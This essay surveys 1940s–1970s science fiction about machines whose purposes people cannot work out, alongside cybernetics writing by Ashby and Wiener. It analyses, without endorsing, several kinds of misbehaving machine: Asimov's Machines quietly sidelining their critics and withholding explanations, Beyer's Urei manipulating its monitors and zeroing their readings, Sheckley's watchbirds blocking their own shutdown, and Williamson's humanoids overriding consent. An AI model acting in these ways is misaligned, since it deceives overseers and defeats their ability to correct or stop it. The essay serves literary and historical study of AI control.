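# Machines whose purposes humans cannot read, in mid-twentieth-century science fiction

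## What it means for a machine's purpose to be unreadable

Between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, science fiction writers in the United States, Britain and Poland described machines that manage, supply, guard or kill people for reasons those people cannot work out. In Frank Herbert's "The Mind Bomb", published in the American magazine *If* in October 1969, an old man named Wheat stands at his window while a vast underground machine puts up a tower across the plaza. He tells his wife that he has watched the machine all his life and still does not know "what its specialty is". She thinks somebody put it there to punish them. He suggests that it may be there to correct them, then asks why it couldn't be purposeless. She replies that it has killed people, and that there has to be some purpose in killing.

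The couple can see the tower and list what the machine has taken away (the gold, most of the books, the right to choose a husband or wife), but they cannot work out its aim from this evidence. An unreadable purpose here means a goal that the people affected cannot work out from what the machine does or says, whether or not they know how it is built.

Not knowing how a machine works is different from not knowing what it is for. Most refrigerator owners could not explain the compressor, but they all know why the refrigerator is in the kitchen. The reverse can be true of an iron tool found in a dead relative's shed, made of two hinged arms and a screw. Every part is visible, and anyone can turn the screw and explain why the arms close. What the relative used it for may remain a mystery until an older neighbour happens to recognise it.

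Wheat asks about both the machine's thinking and its purpose within a minute. "But how does it think?" he asks, and wonders if its thoughts run in a line, like a clock ticking. Then he drops that and asks who told the machine to make such a tower. "That's the question," he says, meaning the one about purpose. Opacity is a broader term. A system is opaque when the people who use it, run it or are judged by it cannot follow its workings or its reasons, so a machine with an unreadable purpose is opaque even if people can see how it works.

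### Ashby's black box

By the mid-1950s, cybernetics offered a theory of how to learn about a machine whose mechanism is hidden. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had named the field, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in 1948. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, gave a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to what he called the Problem of the Black Box. An engineer receives a sealed box with input terminals, to which he may apply any voltage or shock he likes, and output terminals, where he may read the results. He has to deduce what he can about the contents. The problem had once come up literally, when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth returning for repair. A doctor testing a patient with brain damage faces much the same problem, as does a child learning which movement of a door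 handle shifts the latch.

To remove every assumption, Ashby imagines a box that has just fallen from a flying saucer. The investigator can only act on it and record what happens. At 11.18 he does nothing, and the box hums at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 he pushes a switch, and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 he accidentally presses a button marked "!", and the box warms by 20 degrees. On this view, all anyone can learn about the box is some re-coding of that log.

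If a given input in a given state always leads to the same next state, a long enough log lets the investigator write out a complete rule and predict the box's behavior from then on. But the rule does not show him how the box is built inside. Indefinitely many wirings, for example, would produce a circuit that conducts only when two relays are both switched on. Ashby also describes a heavy wheel turning on a spring in a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit with matching values. If the middle of each is covered, nobody can tell them apart by testing, however long the series of tests. Some tests also cannot be repeated. Ashby's example is the investigation of a new type of enemy mine, which may end with the mine going off.

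None of this troubled Ashby much. He argued that even a bicycle is a black box, since nobody sees the forces that hold its metal together, yet children learn to ride. But a child on a bicycle knows what it is for. Ashby's chapter explains why Wheat could never work out the machinery under the plaza from its behaviour, and shows that he might manage without doing so, but it does not explain what the machinery is for.

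In their historical chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021) relate that two founding papers of cybernetics argued in 1943 that feedback can give a machine a purpose, because the machine uses its own output as an input to steer itself. Their oldest example is an oil lamp with a float. When the oil drops, the float opens the flow and restores the level, so an observer can test what the float is for by removing some oil and watching what happens.

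### One behaviour, two goals

Scooping out the oil is an experiment, though, and people who live under a machine may only be able to watch it. An example from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that tries to infer what an agent wants (its "reward") from what it does, shows what they lose when they can't experiment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent on a floor of squares with some walls. From anywhere on the floor, the agent takes the shortest path to a square called x and stays there. Two explanations fit every step it takes. It may want only x, or it may also like another square, y, but less, so that it passes through y only when y lies on a shortest route to x.

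Suppose an agent values x at 10 and y at either 0 or 1, and an observer does not know which. Each step of walking cuts the value of a prize by a fifth, and the agent stops at whichever prize it chooses. If x is three steps to the left and y is three steps to the right, going to x is worth 10 × 0.8³, or 5.12, while going to y is worth either nothing or 0.51. The agent goes left in both cases, so the observer cannot learn the value of y however many times the agent repeats the choice. Suppose instead that the agent starts one step to the left of y, and a wall lengthens its route to x from five steps to thirteen. Going to x is now worth 10 × 0.8¹³, or about 0.55, while going to y is worth either nothing or 0.8. An agent that values only x will still take the long route, but one that also values y slightly will turn right, so the observer can tell them apart.

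Amin and Singh ran simulations on mazes of a hundred squares, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. The best method that saw only a single maze was off by more than 5 on the square it misjudged most. They also proved that an observer who can rearrange the agent's world at will needs only a few experiments to recover its rewards as fully as theory allows, though they call this power unrealistic. The ambiguity extends beyond their example. Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several rewards are typically compatible with the same conduct.

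*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which an observer can, in principle, recover an agent's goal: the observer sees everything, the agent pursues its goal perfectly and carries it unchanged into new surroundings, and the observer can design those surroundings. According to the paper, these conditions probably do not hold for agents built on today's language models. They fail more plainly in Herbert's story, where the machine rearranges Wheat's surroundings and he cannot put up a wall in front of it.

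Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical still. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they conclude that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is directed at a goal, either by watching it or by examining its insides. When a mouse runs to a piece of cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Would it run as fast if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow? In a maze with no cheese, looking for cheese and wandering about amount to the same thing. This is a strong philosophical position, and a purpose can be unreadable even if they are wrong. But the mouse example shows that the experiments with walls assume the observer already has a list of things the agent might care about. Amin and Singh know that the candidates are squares, while Wheat has no such list.

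### Five ways to make a purpose unreadable

Writers created Wheat's predicament in several ways, and a single story may use more than one. The grouping below is this reference's own, not a critic's.

- The machine withholds its reasons. People could follow them if they heard them. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) the computers that run the world economy do not say what they are doing.
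- The reasons exceed human understanding. Such a machine may be perfectly willing to talk. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem made one a lecturer, in *Golem XIV*, and its audience gets only part of the way.
- The makers and their records are gone. Somebody could once have stated the purpose in a sentence. Wheat says the only records that could explain his machine are inside it.
- The founding rule, the instruction its makers built in, is known, but nobody can foresee how the machine will apply it. Jack Williamson's humanoids, robots of 1947, make no secret of their order to serve people and guard them from harm.
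- There may be no purpose at all, only activity that looks as if it ought to have one.

The remedy depends on why the purpose is unreadable. If a machine is withholding its reasons, having it explain more would solve the problem, but not if those reasons are too complex for humans to understand. An archive would show what dead makers wanted, though it wouldn't help people understand the humanoids, because their makers' wishes are already on record.

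Ashby's homeostat, a device with four needles, was a harmless real example of a known rule with unforeseeable results. Its one rule was to change its switches and try again whenever the needles would not settle near the centre. Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations. An onlooker who knows the rule can predict where the needles will end up, but not which combination the machine will stop at. This doesn't matter to anyone when the machine only moves needles on a dial, but people would care a great deal about the settings if the rule were to keep them from harm.

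The case of no purpose is peculiar because evidence cannot rule it out. Amin and Singh note that an agent that values every outcome equally may do anything, so its conduct can match that of an agent with a goal, however many experiments are run. They set this possibility aside in practice because people usually study agents they already believe to want something. Wheat's wife makes the same assumption when she argues from the killings, which is sensible but does not answer his question.

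### A forerunner, and the magazines

Stories about machines that their users no longer understand are older than the computer. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells while a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. No one alive "understood the monster as a whole". The "master brains" who once understood it left full directions when they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion, and the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. Kuno, the story's one rebel, complains that the Machine proceeds, "but not to our goal". Forster leaves open whether it has a goal of its own. Changes arrive under a pressure that nobody can trace, the Central Committee merely announces them, and the Machine finally breaks down without having carried out any plan. The story is mainly about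 lost understanding, and the question of purpose comes up mostly in what Kuno says.

Forster wrote for a literary review, but most of the American stories that followed, from the 1940s on, appeared in cheap monthly magazines. The most relevant to this report are *Astounding Science Fiction*, *Galaxy* and *If*. By 1969 *Galaxy* and *If* were sister titles, and an issue of *If* cost 60 cents.

Science fiction readers in 1950 had grown used to hearing that machines could think, so a thinking machine in a magazine story was an exaggeration of something in the news. Newspapers called the first electronic computers "giant brains", and in 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think*. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, it was the first popular book on the technology. Berkeley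 defined a mechanical brain broadly, as anything that handled information, moved it from one part of itself to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. He included instructions for building one at home out of two light bulbs, some relays and a pair of paper-tape readers. He also forecast machine translation, speech recognition and automated psychotherapy.

By the time "The Mind Bomb" appeared, the magazines were dealing with computers themselves. On the editor's page of the same issue of *If*, Ejler Jakobsson describes his typesetters' computer, which he calls Baby Machine. It is about seven feet tall and controls older machines that men once operated, and "the men who understood those are gone". The men who remain depend on it for their living, and they nervously eye the door by which the others left while the machines turn out mangled words. The page is a joke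 that also advertises Jakobsson's move to another printer, so it is weak evidence about any real print shop. In his account, only the mechanism is opaque, since everybody in the shop knows that the computer is there to set type and can see that it is doing it badly.

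## Machines that manage and supply people, 1947 to 1955

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" have their purpose written on their chests. Under the serial number, a yellow nameplate reads "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." When the story appeared in Astounding Science Fiction in 1947, a line under the title gave away the ending: to serve and obey mankind was good, but to protect it was to destroy it. Readers therefore began the story knowing the rule and its result, but not how one led to the other.

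John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine, had wanted this kind of story for years. According to *Doorway Into Time* (Moskowitz, 1965), he pressed his writers to ask how new technology would change people's everyday behaviour. *Galaxy*, a rival that started in 1950, extended his policy and put even more weight on psychology. Most of the stories below come from these two magazines, and they are far more about living with a machine than about building one.

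### A rule with no limit

Williamson's hero, Underhill, sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. They are big and clumsy, and he has to tell his own android "Set table" twice, slowly and in the right pitch, to get it to lay the table. Then a new showroom appears on a vacant lot, full of small black humanoids that greet him by name. The next morning, one brings a form to his office for him to sign over all his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. The humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, its name for the rule on the nameplate. That evening he drives through a stop light, and the humanoid that pulls him over says that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

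The humanoids answer whatever he asks, and their reasoning is easy to follow. Cars kill people, so a machine that must guard people from harm will keep them from driving. But nearly everything people do carries some risk, and the rule sets no limit on how much is acceptable. It also doesn't cover what a humanoid should do when someone orders it to leave them in danger. The nameplate puts obeying before guarding, but in practice the humanoids always choose guarding.

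The humanoids also broaden the rule slightly whenever they explain it. In a sales talk, one tells Underhill that they exist "to increase the happiness and safety of mankind", though the word "happiness" does not appear on the nameplate. If unhappiness is a kind of harm, a humanoid has to guard a man against his own discontent, and any objection he makes to the service gives the humanoid more to do.

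Early in the story, Underhill whistles as he mends a kitchen screen with a hammer and nails. The humanoids later stop people from doing such work. They also forbid his wife to cook, and his daughter, who was going to be a great musician, loses interest after hearing a humanoid play. A Kirkus review of Williamson's later novel, *The Humanoids*, describes the outcome as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new.

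Underhill's resistance lasts about a day, and the humanoids never have to use force. One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work any more. A customer returns last week's android. The bank, impressed by the Institute's large deposit, refuses him another loan. His wife's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge who turns out to have invented the humanoids, makes a more serious attempt to stop them. Sledge had discovered a new physical force, seen people turn it into weapons that ruined his planet, and built the humanoids to stop people from doing so again. Because he trusted nobody, he made sure that no human, including himself, could change the Prime Directive. In Underhill's garage he builds a device to destroy the humanoids' central brain, 109 light-years away. It fails because the humanoids have already shielded the brain.

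The humanoids then operate on Sledge. They say they have removed a tumour, and he wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them. Tangent Online's review of the *Dimension X* radio version calls the treatment lobotomy. Underhill rides home in a car he is not allowed to drive, assures the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation, and folds his hands on his knees.

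Sledge understood the machines' mechanism and had written their rule himself, so more information would not have helped him. He had no way to foresee everything the rule would come to cover, or to correct it once he saw the problem. Norbert Wiener soon warned the public about machines that carry out instructions too literally.

*Perfect Servants*, an essay on the Troynovant website, compares the humanoids' nameplate with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and finds the same basic points in both. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. His Second Law tells it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Protection therefore outranks obedience for Asimov's robots too, and a robot that took the inaction clause as seriously as the humanoids do would also have to stop people from driving.

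### Four small errors

Three years after Williamson's story, Asimov let machines bound by the First Law run the world economy. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), is set in 2052. Four huge computers, the Machines, each plan production for one Region of the Earth, and they have ended war, unemployment and famine. In the Deseret News (2026) summary of the plot, the Machines "are starting to glitch", and it at first looks that way to Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator. World Steel has overproduced by twenty thousand long tons, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are falling short, and a food plant at Tientsin in China has laid men off.

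None of this hurts anyone much. But the Machines should not make errors at all, and Byerley fears that people will lose faith in them and go back to fighting. He asks a Machine to account for the steel, and it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." He tours the four Regions and then takes his findings to Susan Calvin, a specialist in robot behaviour who is nearly seventy. They reach her conclusion in the steps below, the first three of which rule out other explanations.

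1. The Machines are not faulty. Vincent Silver, the research director, says that they correct themselves and that an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature.
2. Nobody is feeding them false figures. Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region, explains that a Machine rejects any figure that clashes with everything else it has. If someone enters an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit for Iowa, it will not give an answer.
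3. Disobedience cannot be the cause. Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a club of powerful men who dislike taking orders from a Machine. Calvin answers that the Machine learns how far each man strays and allows for it. If a director always makes a tenth more steel than the Machine asks for, for example, it can ask for 100,000 tons when it wants 110,000.
4. If the Machines, the figures and the managers are all ruled out as causes of error, then there has been no error, and the Machines intended what happened.
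5. A Machine works for everybody at once, so its First Law must forbid it to harm humanity or to let humanity come to harm.
6. Economic upheaval harms humanity most, and the likeliest cause of it in future is the destruction of the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves first.
7. The men who have lost out belong to the Society for Humanity. The Machines are moving their opponents out of positions of influence, as gently as they can.
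8. The Machine's reply about the steel was a refusal. It would not admit an explanation, because knowing the truth would hurt people.

Calvin is the heroine of the earlier stories and usually right, and Asimov gives her the last word, but her evidence is weaker than her manner suggests. Her conclusion depends on the Machines being incapable of error. Byerley has this from Silver, who may be right but admits that no human being could check it, because people did not design the Machines directly. Mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated the process through ten steps.

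Growing complexity could also explain the waste in the East, which has risen from about 0.001 percent of output to nearly 0.1 percent. The administrator there, Ching Hso-lin, points out that the yeast industry has grown twentyfold in ten years and now has two thousand strains to feed, some of which need seventeen different amino acids. He expects more mistakes in a more complicated business, and Calvin never answers this argument.

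The evidence linking the Society to the failures is also weaker than it looks. Byerley finds members behind the steel, canal and mercury problems, but nobody connects the Society with the layoffs at Tientsin. His suspect in the East is Rama Vrasayana, who lost an iodine plant, a case that was not on the original list. Byerley does not say how many members are doing well, or how many managers who are not members have failed. Since the Society recruits factory heads and directors, some members are bound to turn up at large companies in trouble. If one senior manager in twenty belonged, a board of ten would include at least one member about 40 percent of the time by chance, and Byerley can be sure of only one at the mercury company. The five members he finds among the directors of World Steel are harder to attribute to chance.

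Two of the cases do point towards Calvin's view. A competitor with a better process opened in Vrasayana's city, and the Machine, which exists partly to prevent such conflicts, allowed it without warning him to modernise or merge. Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer, left heavy rainfall out of his calculations and caused a cave-in. He swore that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. If he was telling the truth, the Machine deliberately misled him. A copy of the first answer would show whether he was, but the official who tells Byerley about it can't find the file. Byerley could also have compared how often the Machine fails to warn members of the Society with how often it fails to warn everybody else.

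An experiment would be harder. The observers in Amin and Singh's work learned what an agent wanted by rearranging its surroundings, and Byerley might try something similar by inventing a few disloyal managers. But according to Mackenzie, a Machine would notice that the invented managers did not fit the rest of its data. Calvin does predict that Byerley will meet trouble at every turn if he outlaws the Society. He doesn't outlaw it in the story, and failure would prove little. He plans to bar people from executive jobs unless they sign an oath, and many of them might object even if no Machine interfered.

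The Machine's reply can be read in several ways. Silver suggests that it lacked the data for a definite answer, or that the First Law would not let it admit it could answer data implying harm to a human being. Calvin takes the reply as a polite refusal. Ordinary readers would probably think it meant that no explanation was possible. Early in the evening, Calvin tells Byerley that the Machines have so little personality that her one method is "virtually useless" on them. An hour or so later, she asks him to rely on a guess "based on a lifetime's experience with robots". Her guess is good and fits what happened, but the same events could also be explained by a very large economy beginning to go slightly wrong.

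If Calvin is right, the Machines are withholding reasons that anyone could follow, since she explains them to Byerley in a few minutes. She does not seem to worry that this breaks the secrecy she has just called necessary. Byerley may not count as a human, though, because in the previous story she concludes that he is probably a robot. But she says "only the Machines know" the ultimate good of humanity toward which they are taking people. It might be a farming society with fewer people, complete urbanization, a rigid caste system, or anarchy.

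### The case for letting the Machines rule

Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, and Calvin answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it did not understand. The Machines understand these forces and have ended wars that earlier generations thought inevitable. They also treat their enemies with remarkable care. Vrasayana gets an engineer's job at the new plant, and nobody dies in the cave-in. A human government that felt threatened would be rougher. Even Byerley, a decent man, proposes banning the Society during his conversation with Calvin.

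Asimov also makes the inability to explain a judgment seem less troubling. Mackenzie describes cotton buyers who pull a tuft from a bale, feel it, touch it with the tongue, and sort the cotton into one of about a dozen classes. They cannot say how they do it, but the industry trusts them, and the Machines cannot yet replace them. The comparison suggests that people who accept unexplained judgments from a cotton buyer should also accept them from a Machine with a much better record.

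The comparison helps Calvin less than it first seems to. A mill owner doesn't know how the buyer grades cotton, but he knows what grading is for, and he can spin the cotton to see whether it was any good. Nobody can judge Calvin's Machines this way. If a caste system might turn out to be the ultimate good, no misfortune can count as evidence that the Machines have failed, because it might be a step towards something better. Her appeal to history also falls short, because the Machines single out their critics and move them to less important jobs, which bad weather and falling prices never did.

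Even so, people in 2052 are fed and at peace, and Calvin reasonably thinks they are better off, so the story is more than a warning. When Byerley says "How horrible!", she replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!", and her "perhaps" is fair given what she knows.

### An experiment with newspapers

William Gray Beyer's short novel *The Deadly Thinkers* (*Science Fiction Quarterly*, May 1951) uses the idea of a computer that designs its successor in a more ordinary thriller. A simpler machine worked out most of the circuits for Urei (Unified Reflexive Electronic Integrator), which covers almost a square mile and rises nearly five hundred feet, counting the part underground. Its crew of physicists, chemists and technicians between them know every relay and memory cell, but "there was no ground upon which they could meet" and understand the whole. The attendants of E. M. Forster's Machine, in 1909, also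 understood only their own parts of it.

Benton, one of the crew, is showing Urei a newspaper when he feels something make him turn to page thirty-one. Three articles continue there, about a moon rocket, atomic energy and a quarrel between East and West, and he can't tell which one the machine wanted. His chief, Dr. Albie, thinks Benton is overtired but agrees to a proper test. He will show Urei the first halves of articles on all three subjects, try not to turn to the rest, and see whether anything makes him. Four suitcases of thought-detecting apparatus will be used to monitor the test.

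The method is a sensible way to find out a machine's priorities, and it works. Every time Albie starts to put down a paper about East and West, he picks it up again, finds the right page and holds it up without noticing. Benton sees this and watches the needles jump. When he opens the cases afterwards, the pointers that should have stayed at the highest readings are all at zero.

Urei can control the experimenter and tamper with the results, so the test cannot produce a record that the two men could show to anyone else. The narrator tells readers outright that Urei expects a war and does not want a bomb dropped on it. Urei hides this purpose from the crew by making sure that anything odd always has an innocent explanation.

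### How the watchbirds learn what murder is

In Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (*Galaxy*, February 1953), flying machines patrol above cities to stop murders. Each watchbird detects the changes in brain and body that come before a killing and stuns the would-be murderer. Because some killers don't show the usual signs, the engineers give the birds learning circuits, and each bird passes on what it learns to the others by radio. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, is uneasy from the start about leaving a human problem to a machine, but he has a government contract, and the number of murders soon falls.

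The birds start with a definition of murder, roughly violence by which one living organism stops the functions of another. The intended meaning is obvious, and for a while the birds stop people from shooting and stabbing each other. But the definition isn't limited to human beings, so the birds begin to interfere with the slaughter of steers. It also makes no exception for lawful killing, so an executioner counts as a murderer. A surgeon with a knife looks much like a man about to stab someone, and a patient may die because a bird has prevented the operation.

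The watchbirds extend their protection from animals to insects and then to plants, so farmers can no longer harvest crops. They also treat animals that hunt as killers. Finally, they start protecting machinery. A driver who turns off a running car stops its functions, which the birds count as killing it. By the same reasoning a watchbird is alive, so the birds consider anyone who tries to switch one off a murderer and will not allow it.

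Each extension is small. Killing a steer is quite like killing a man, and swatting a fly is a little like killing a steer. A learner that accepts a new case whenever it closely resembles an old one can end up far from its first cases, because it also compares new cases with those it has accepted along the way. The birds can get from shooting a man to parking a car, which nobody would confuse, because they never have to compare the two directly.

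Williamson's humanoids have a fixed rule and will explain how it applies, whereas the watchbirds keep changing what their rule means and tell only one another. People know the original definition, but they learn what the birds have added to it only when one swoops. The government is slow to act, partly because the birds have reduced murder, and by the time the harvest is in danger nobody can call them back.

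The manufacturers respond by building the Hawk, an armoured hunter that is faster than a watchbird and exists only to kill watchbirds. They let it learn as well, so that it can keep up with its prey. Gelsen sees the flaw in this. In the last lines, a Hawk circling above the countryside discovers that there are other kinds of living organism, which it will also have to kill. The Hawk has interpreted its target too broadly, just as the watchbirds did with murder, and the manufacturers still have no way to tell either machine that it has misunderstood.

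### A complaint about the milk

In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (*Galaxy*, November 1955), a network of automatic factories still supplies the survivors of a world war that ended years ago. Engineers built the network before or during the war to keep supplying the population whatever happened above ground. Driverless trucks bring milk, clothing and tools to the survivors' scattered settlements among the ruins. But the factories are rapidly using up the planet's raw materials, and the survivors want to take over production before the materials run out.

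The people know the network's founding rule, which is to keep supplying them until they can supply themselves. But the network collects the ore and fuel they would need to start production, so they cannot meet the condition that would make it stop. The engineers presumably intended that condition to end the arrangement, but the factories' success at their job keeps it from being met.

A man named O'Neill and his friends first try refusing the goods. They wreck a delivery in front of the truck that brought it, but the network treats the loss as a supply problem and sends replacements. Shouting at the truck is useless, though it carries a complaint form for the faults that the designers thought a product might have. Every message the network is designed to handle, however angry, leads to more deliveries. If a customer reports sour milk, the factory sends fresh milk.

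So they complain that the milk is "pizzled", a word they have made up to be meaningless. The factory would answer a meaningful complaint with the usual remedy for its category. Because this one fits no category, the factory has to find out what the fault is before it can correct it, and it sends a talking representative to investigate.

The men's plan brings out a representative from Dick's factory, but it doesn't get them what they want. The representative can discuss the milk and state the network's instructions, but it has no authority to change them. The men want to tell it that the whole system should shut down, which isn't a product defect. Asimov's Machine understands Byerley's question and declines to explain, whereas the factory's representative listens but can only collect information for a factory that will go on making milk.

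O'Neill then tries to use the rule against the machines. The factories all need tungsten, which has become scarce, so the men pile some up where collecting machines from more than one factory will find it. The machines fight over the pile, and the factories begin to make weapons and go to war with each other. This time the humans have predicted the network's behaviour correctly. The deliveries stop, as they wanted, but life in the settlements becomes much harder because people have nothing yet to replace the supplies.

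The local factory eventually appears dead. When the men explore it, they find the lowest levels still running and a tube shooting small metal capsules across the landscape. They break one open and find tiny machines, which set to work on the nearest material and begin to build a miniature factory. One of the men suggests that some capsules may be going fast enough to leave the Earth, and that there could be automatic factories all over the universe.

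The sabotage fails because O'Neill does not know how the network would protect its ability to keep operating, though he has learned what it is for and how it behaves when it is short of tungsten. He had seen nothing in years of milk deliveries that would have led him to expect the capsules. The engineers may have planned them, or the factories may have devised them under attack, but the difference hardly matters to the people who want their planet back.

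### Rules that fit in a sentence

Each of these machines has a rule or an aim that somebody can state, though in Urei's case only the narrator can. This gives the characters something to argue with. Sledge might have written a line about consent into the Prime Directive before he locked it, and the watchbirds' makers might have put "human" in front of "organism". Such changes could fail in new ways, but we can say where to make them. A reader can also trace each restriction the humanoids impose to the words on their nameplate.

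In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It answers, "Yes, now there is a God," and strikes down the man who jumps for the switch. The engineers built the machine to pool knowledge and answer questions, but they cannot predict from that purpose what it will do next. Unlike the characters in the stories above, they have no Prime Directive to look up or definition to correct. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020) quotes the story at length.

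Hipple finds such meetings with an apparent deity throughout the science fiction of the period, and there are traces of them in the earlier stories. Underhill thinks of the humanoids as angels of a god "arisen out of the machine", and Calvin makes the same pun in Latin. But the machinery in those stories is more familiar, with its serial number, its deposit at the bank and its willingness to explain itself to anyone who asks. Hipple also cites the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who complained that stories about superhuman minds are hard to write because so much of the action would make no sense to normal people. Brown avoids the problem by ending his story almost as soon as the machine has spoken. Writers who wanted to sustain a whole novel about such a machine had to give the human characters something to do even though they could not understand it.

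## What scientists said about machines beyond their makers' understanding, 1948 to 1966

On 28 December 1948, about a year and a half after the humanoids first appeared in *Astounding*, the French newspaper *Le Monde* ran a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar. In it, Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect figures on subjects such as production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how a situation was likely to develop. He thought the human brain was plainly inadequate to politics and that a machine might make up for this. But a State with such a machine, he wrote, would also be the best-informed player in every game its citizens played. He called Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful state of seventeenth-century philosophy, a pleasant joke by comparison.

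Asimov gave his Machines much the same work in 1950. The resemblance is no evidence that he had seen the review, since economic planning was a common subject at the time.

Wiener discussed the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book for the general public. He feared that people might use a machine for governing to tighten their hold over everybody else. He did not expect such a machine to seize control by itself, because the machines of the day were far too crude. He also warned that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will take its instructions literally, while one that can learn will not necessarily decide as its owners would have.

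In 1949 Wiener was unsure that the machines themselves were harmless. In an essay that year, which Vice quotes, he called every bit of independence given to a learning machine "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". The essay stayed unpublished, according to a *New York Times* article by John Markoff reposted on the website BeyondTHC, so hardly anybody read it at the time. By about 1952 he was calmer, and wrote that the dangers of the machine were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

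The British mathematician Alan Turing was less reassuring. In 1951 he said that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that humans as a species would still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He did not explain how people would recognise those moments. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes another passage from the same year, in which Turing expects machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage to take control.

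### Understanding that arrives too late

Wiener dealt with that problem in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. A press clipping from the period, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, has his photograph and the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". But in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the version of the lecture that *Science* printed, his argument depends on machines being fast and able to learn, not on their being evil.

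Wiener begins with machines that learn, because most people believed that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". The simplest game-playing machine gives a fixed numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces or their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. Its opponents soon notice that it is rigid and learn how to trick it. A better machine stops from time to time, goes through the record of past games, and calculates which weights would have matched the games it won. It then plays with the new weights, and the old tricks may fail. By 1959 machines of this kind could beat their own programmers at draughts (checkers) after 10 to 20 hours of play. People who had played against these machines told Wiener that the machines showed originality.

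Wiener also raises the problem of speed. He concedes that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but they may need longer than the machine takes to finish its task, possibly generations longer. The IBM 704, a large computer of the late 1950s, could do up to 12,000 additions a second. A clerk who needed five seconds for each addition would take nearly seventeen hours to check one second of the machine's work.

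An off switch may therefore not be enough. Wiener compares the people in charge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. Someone with a finger on the switch is just as helpless if he learns of the trouble only after it has happened. Ashby had been content to leave a black box closed as long as he had a long enough log of its behaviour, but Wiener's machine may do its damage before the log is long enough to be useful.

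Programming also leaves the designer without any working knowledge of what Wiener calls the machine's "real tactical intentions". The designer still knows the overall aim, since he supplied it, but he may not know the purpose of a particular move.

If all this is right, people who start a machine that they cannot stop in time should first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Wiener's gravest example is a machine that learns when to push the button in a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would leave no one alive. A game might give ten points for each enemy base destroyed and subtract five for each of one's own cities lost. A plan that destroys twelve bases and loses twenty cities would then score 20, while a truce would score 0. Under the game's rules, the machine would be right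 to choose the plan.

This advice would not have helped Williamson's inventor, Sledge, who was quite sure of his purpose. Wiener's other recommendation, that our understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance, is more useful. He rejects the assumption that the faster we put new powers to use, the better. Following his recommendation would mean delaying some machines that already work, and he does not say who should decide on the delay or how long it should last.

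### The broom and the monkey's paw

Wiener explains all this with old stories about magic. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy left alone enchants a broom to fetch water, but he cannot stop it and is close to drowning when his master comes back. Wiener adds that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the charm to stop the broom, he might have drowned before he found it.

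In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a sergeant major brings home from India a talisman that grants three wishes to each of three people. He passes it to a friend, who wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where the friend's son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the young man, and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is sending £200. The father then wishes his son back. A ghost knocks at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away. A faster reaction would not have helped, because the father had left out a condition so obvious that he never thought of it as part of the wish.

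Wiener's own example from industry is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Dick's "Autofac", published in *Galaxy* five years before, describes something very similar. Wiener's case is milder because the owner can turn the factory off.

Wiener expects such endings outside fairy tales as well, because two parties foreign to each other are working together towards one purpose, and one of them has been told only part of it. The humanoids would fit this description, although Wiener does not mention them.

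### Samuel's refutation

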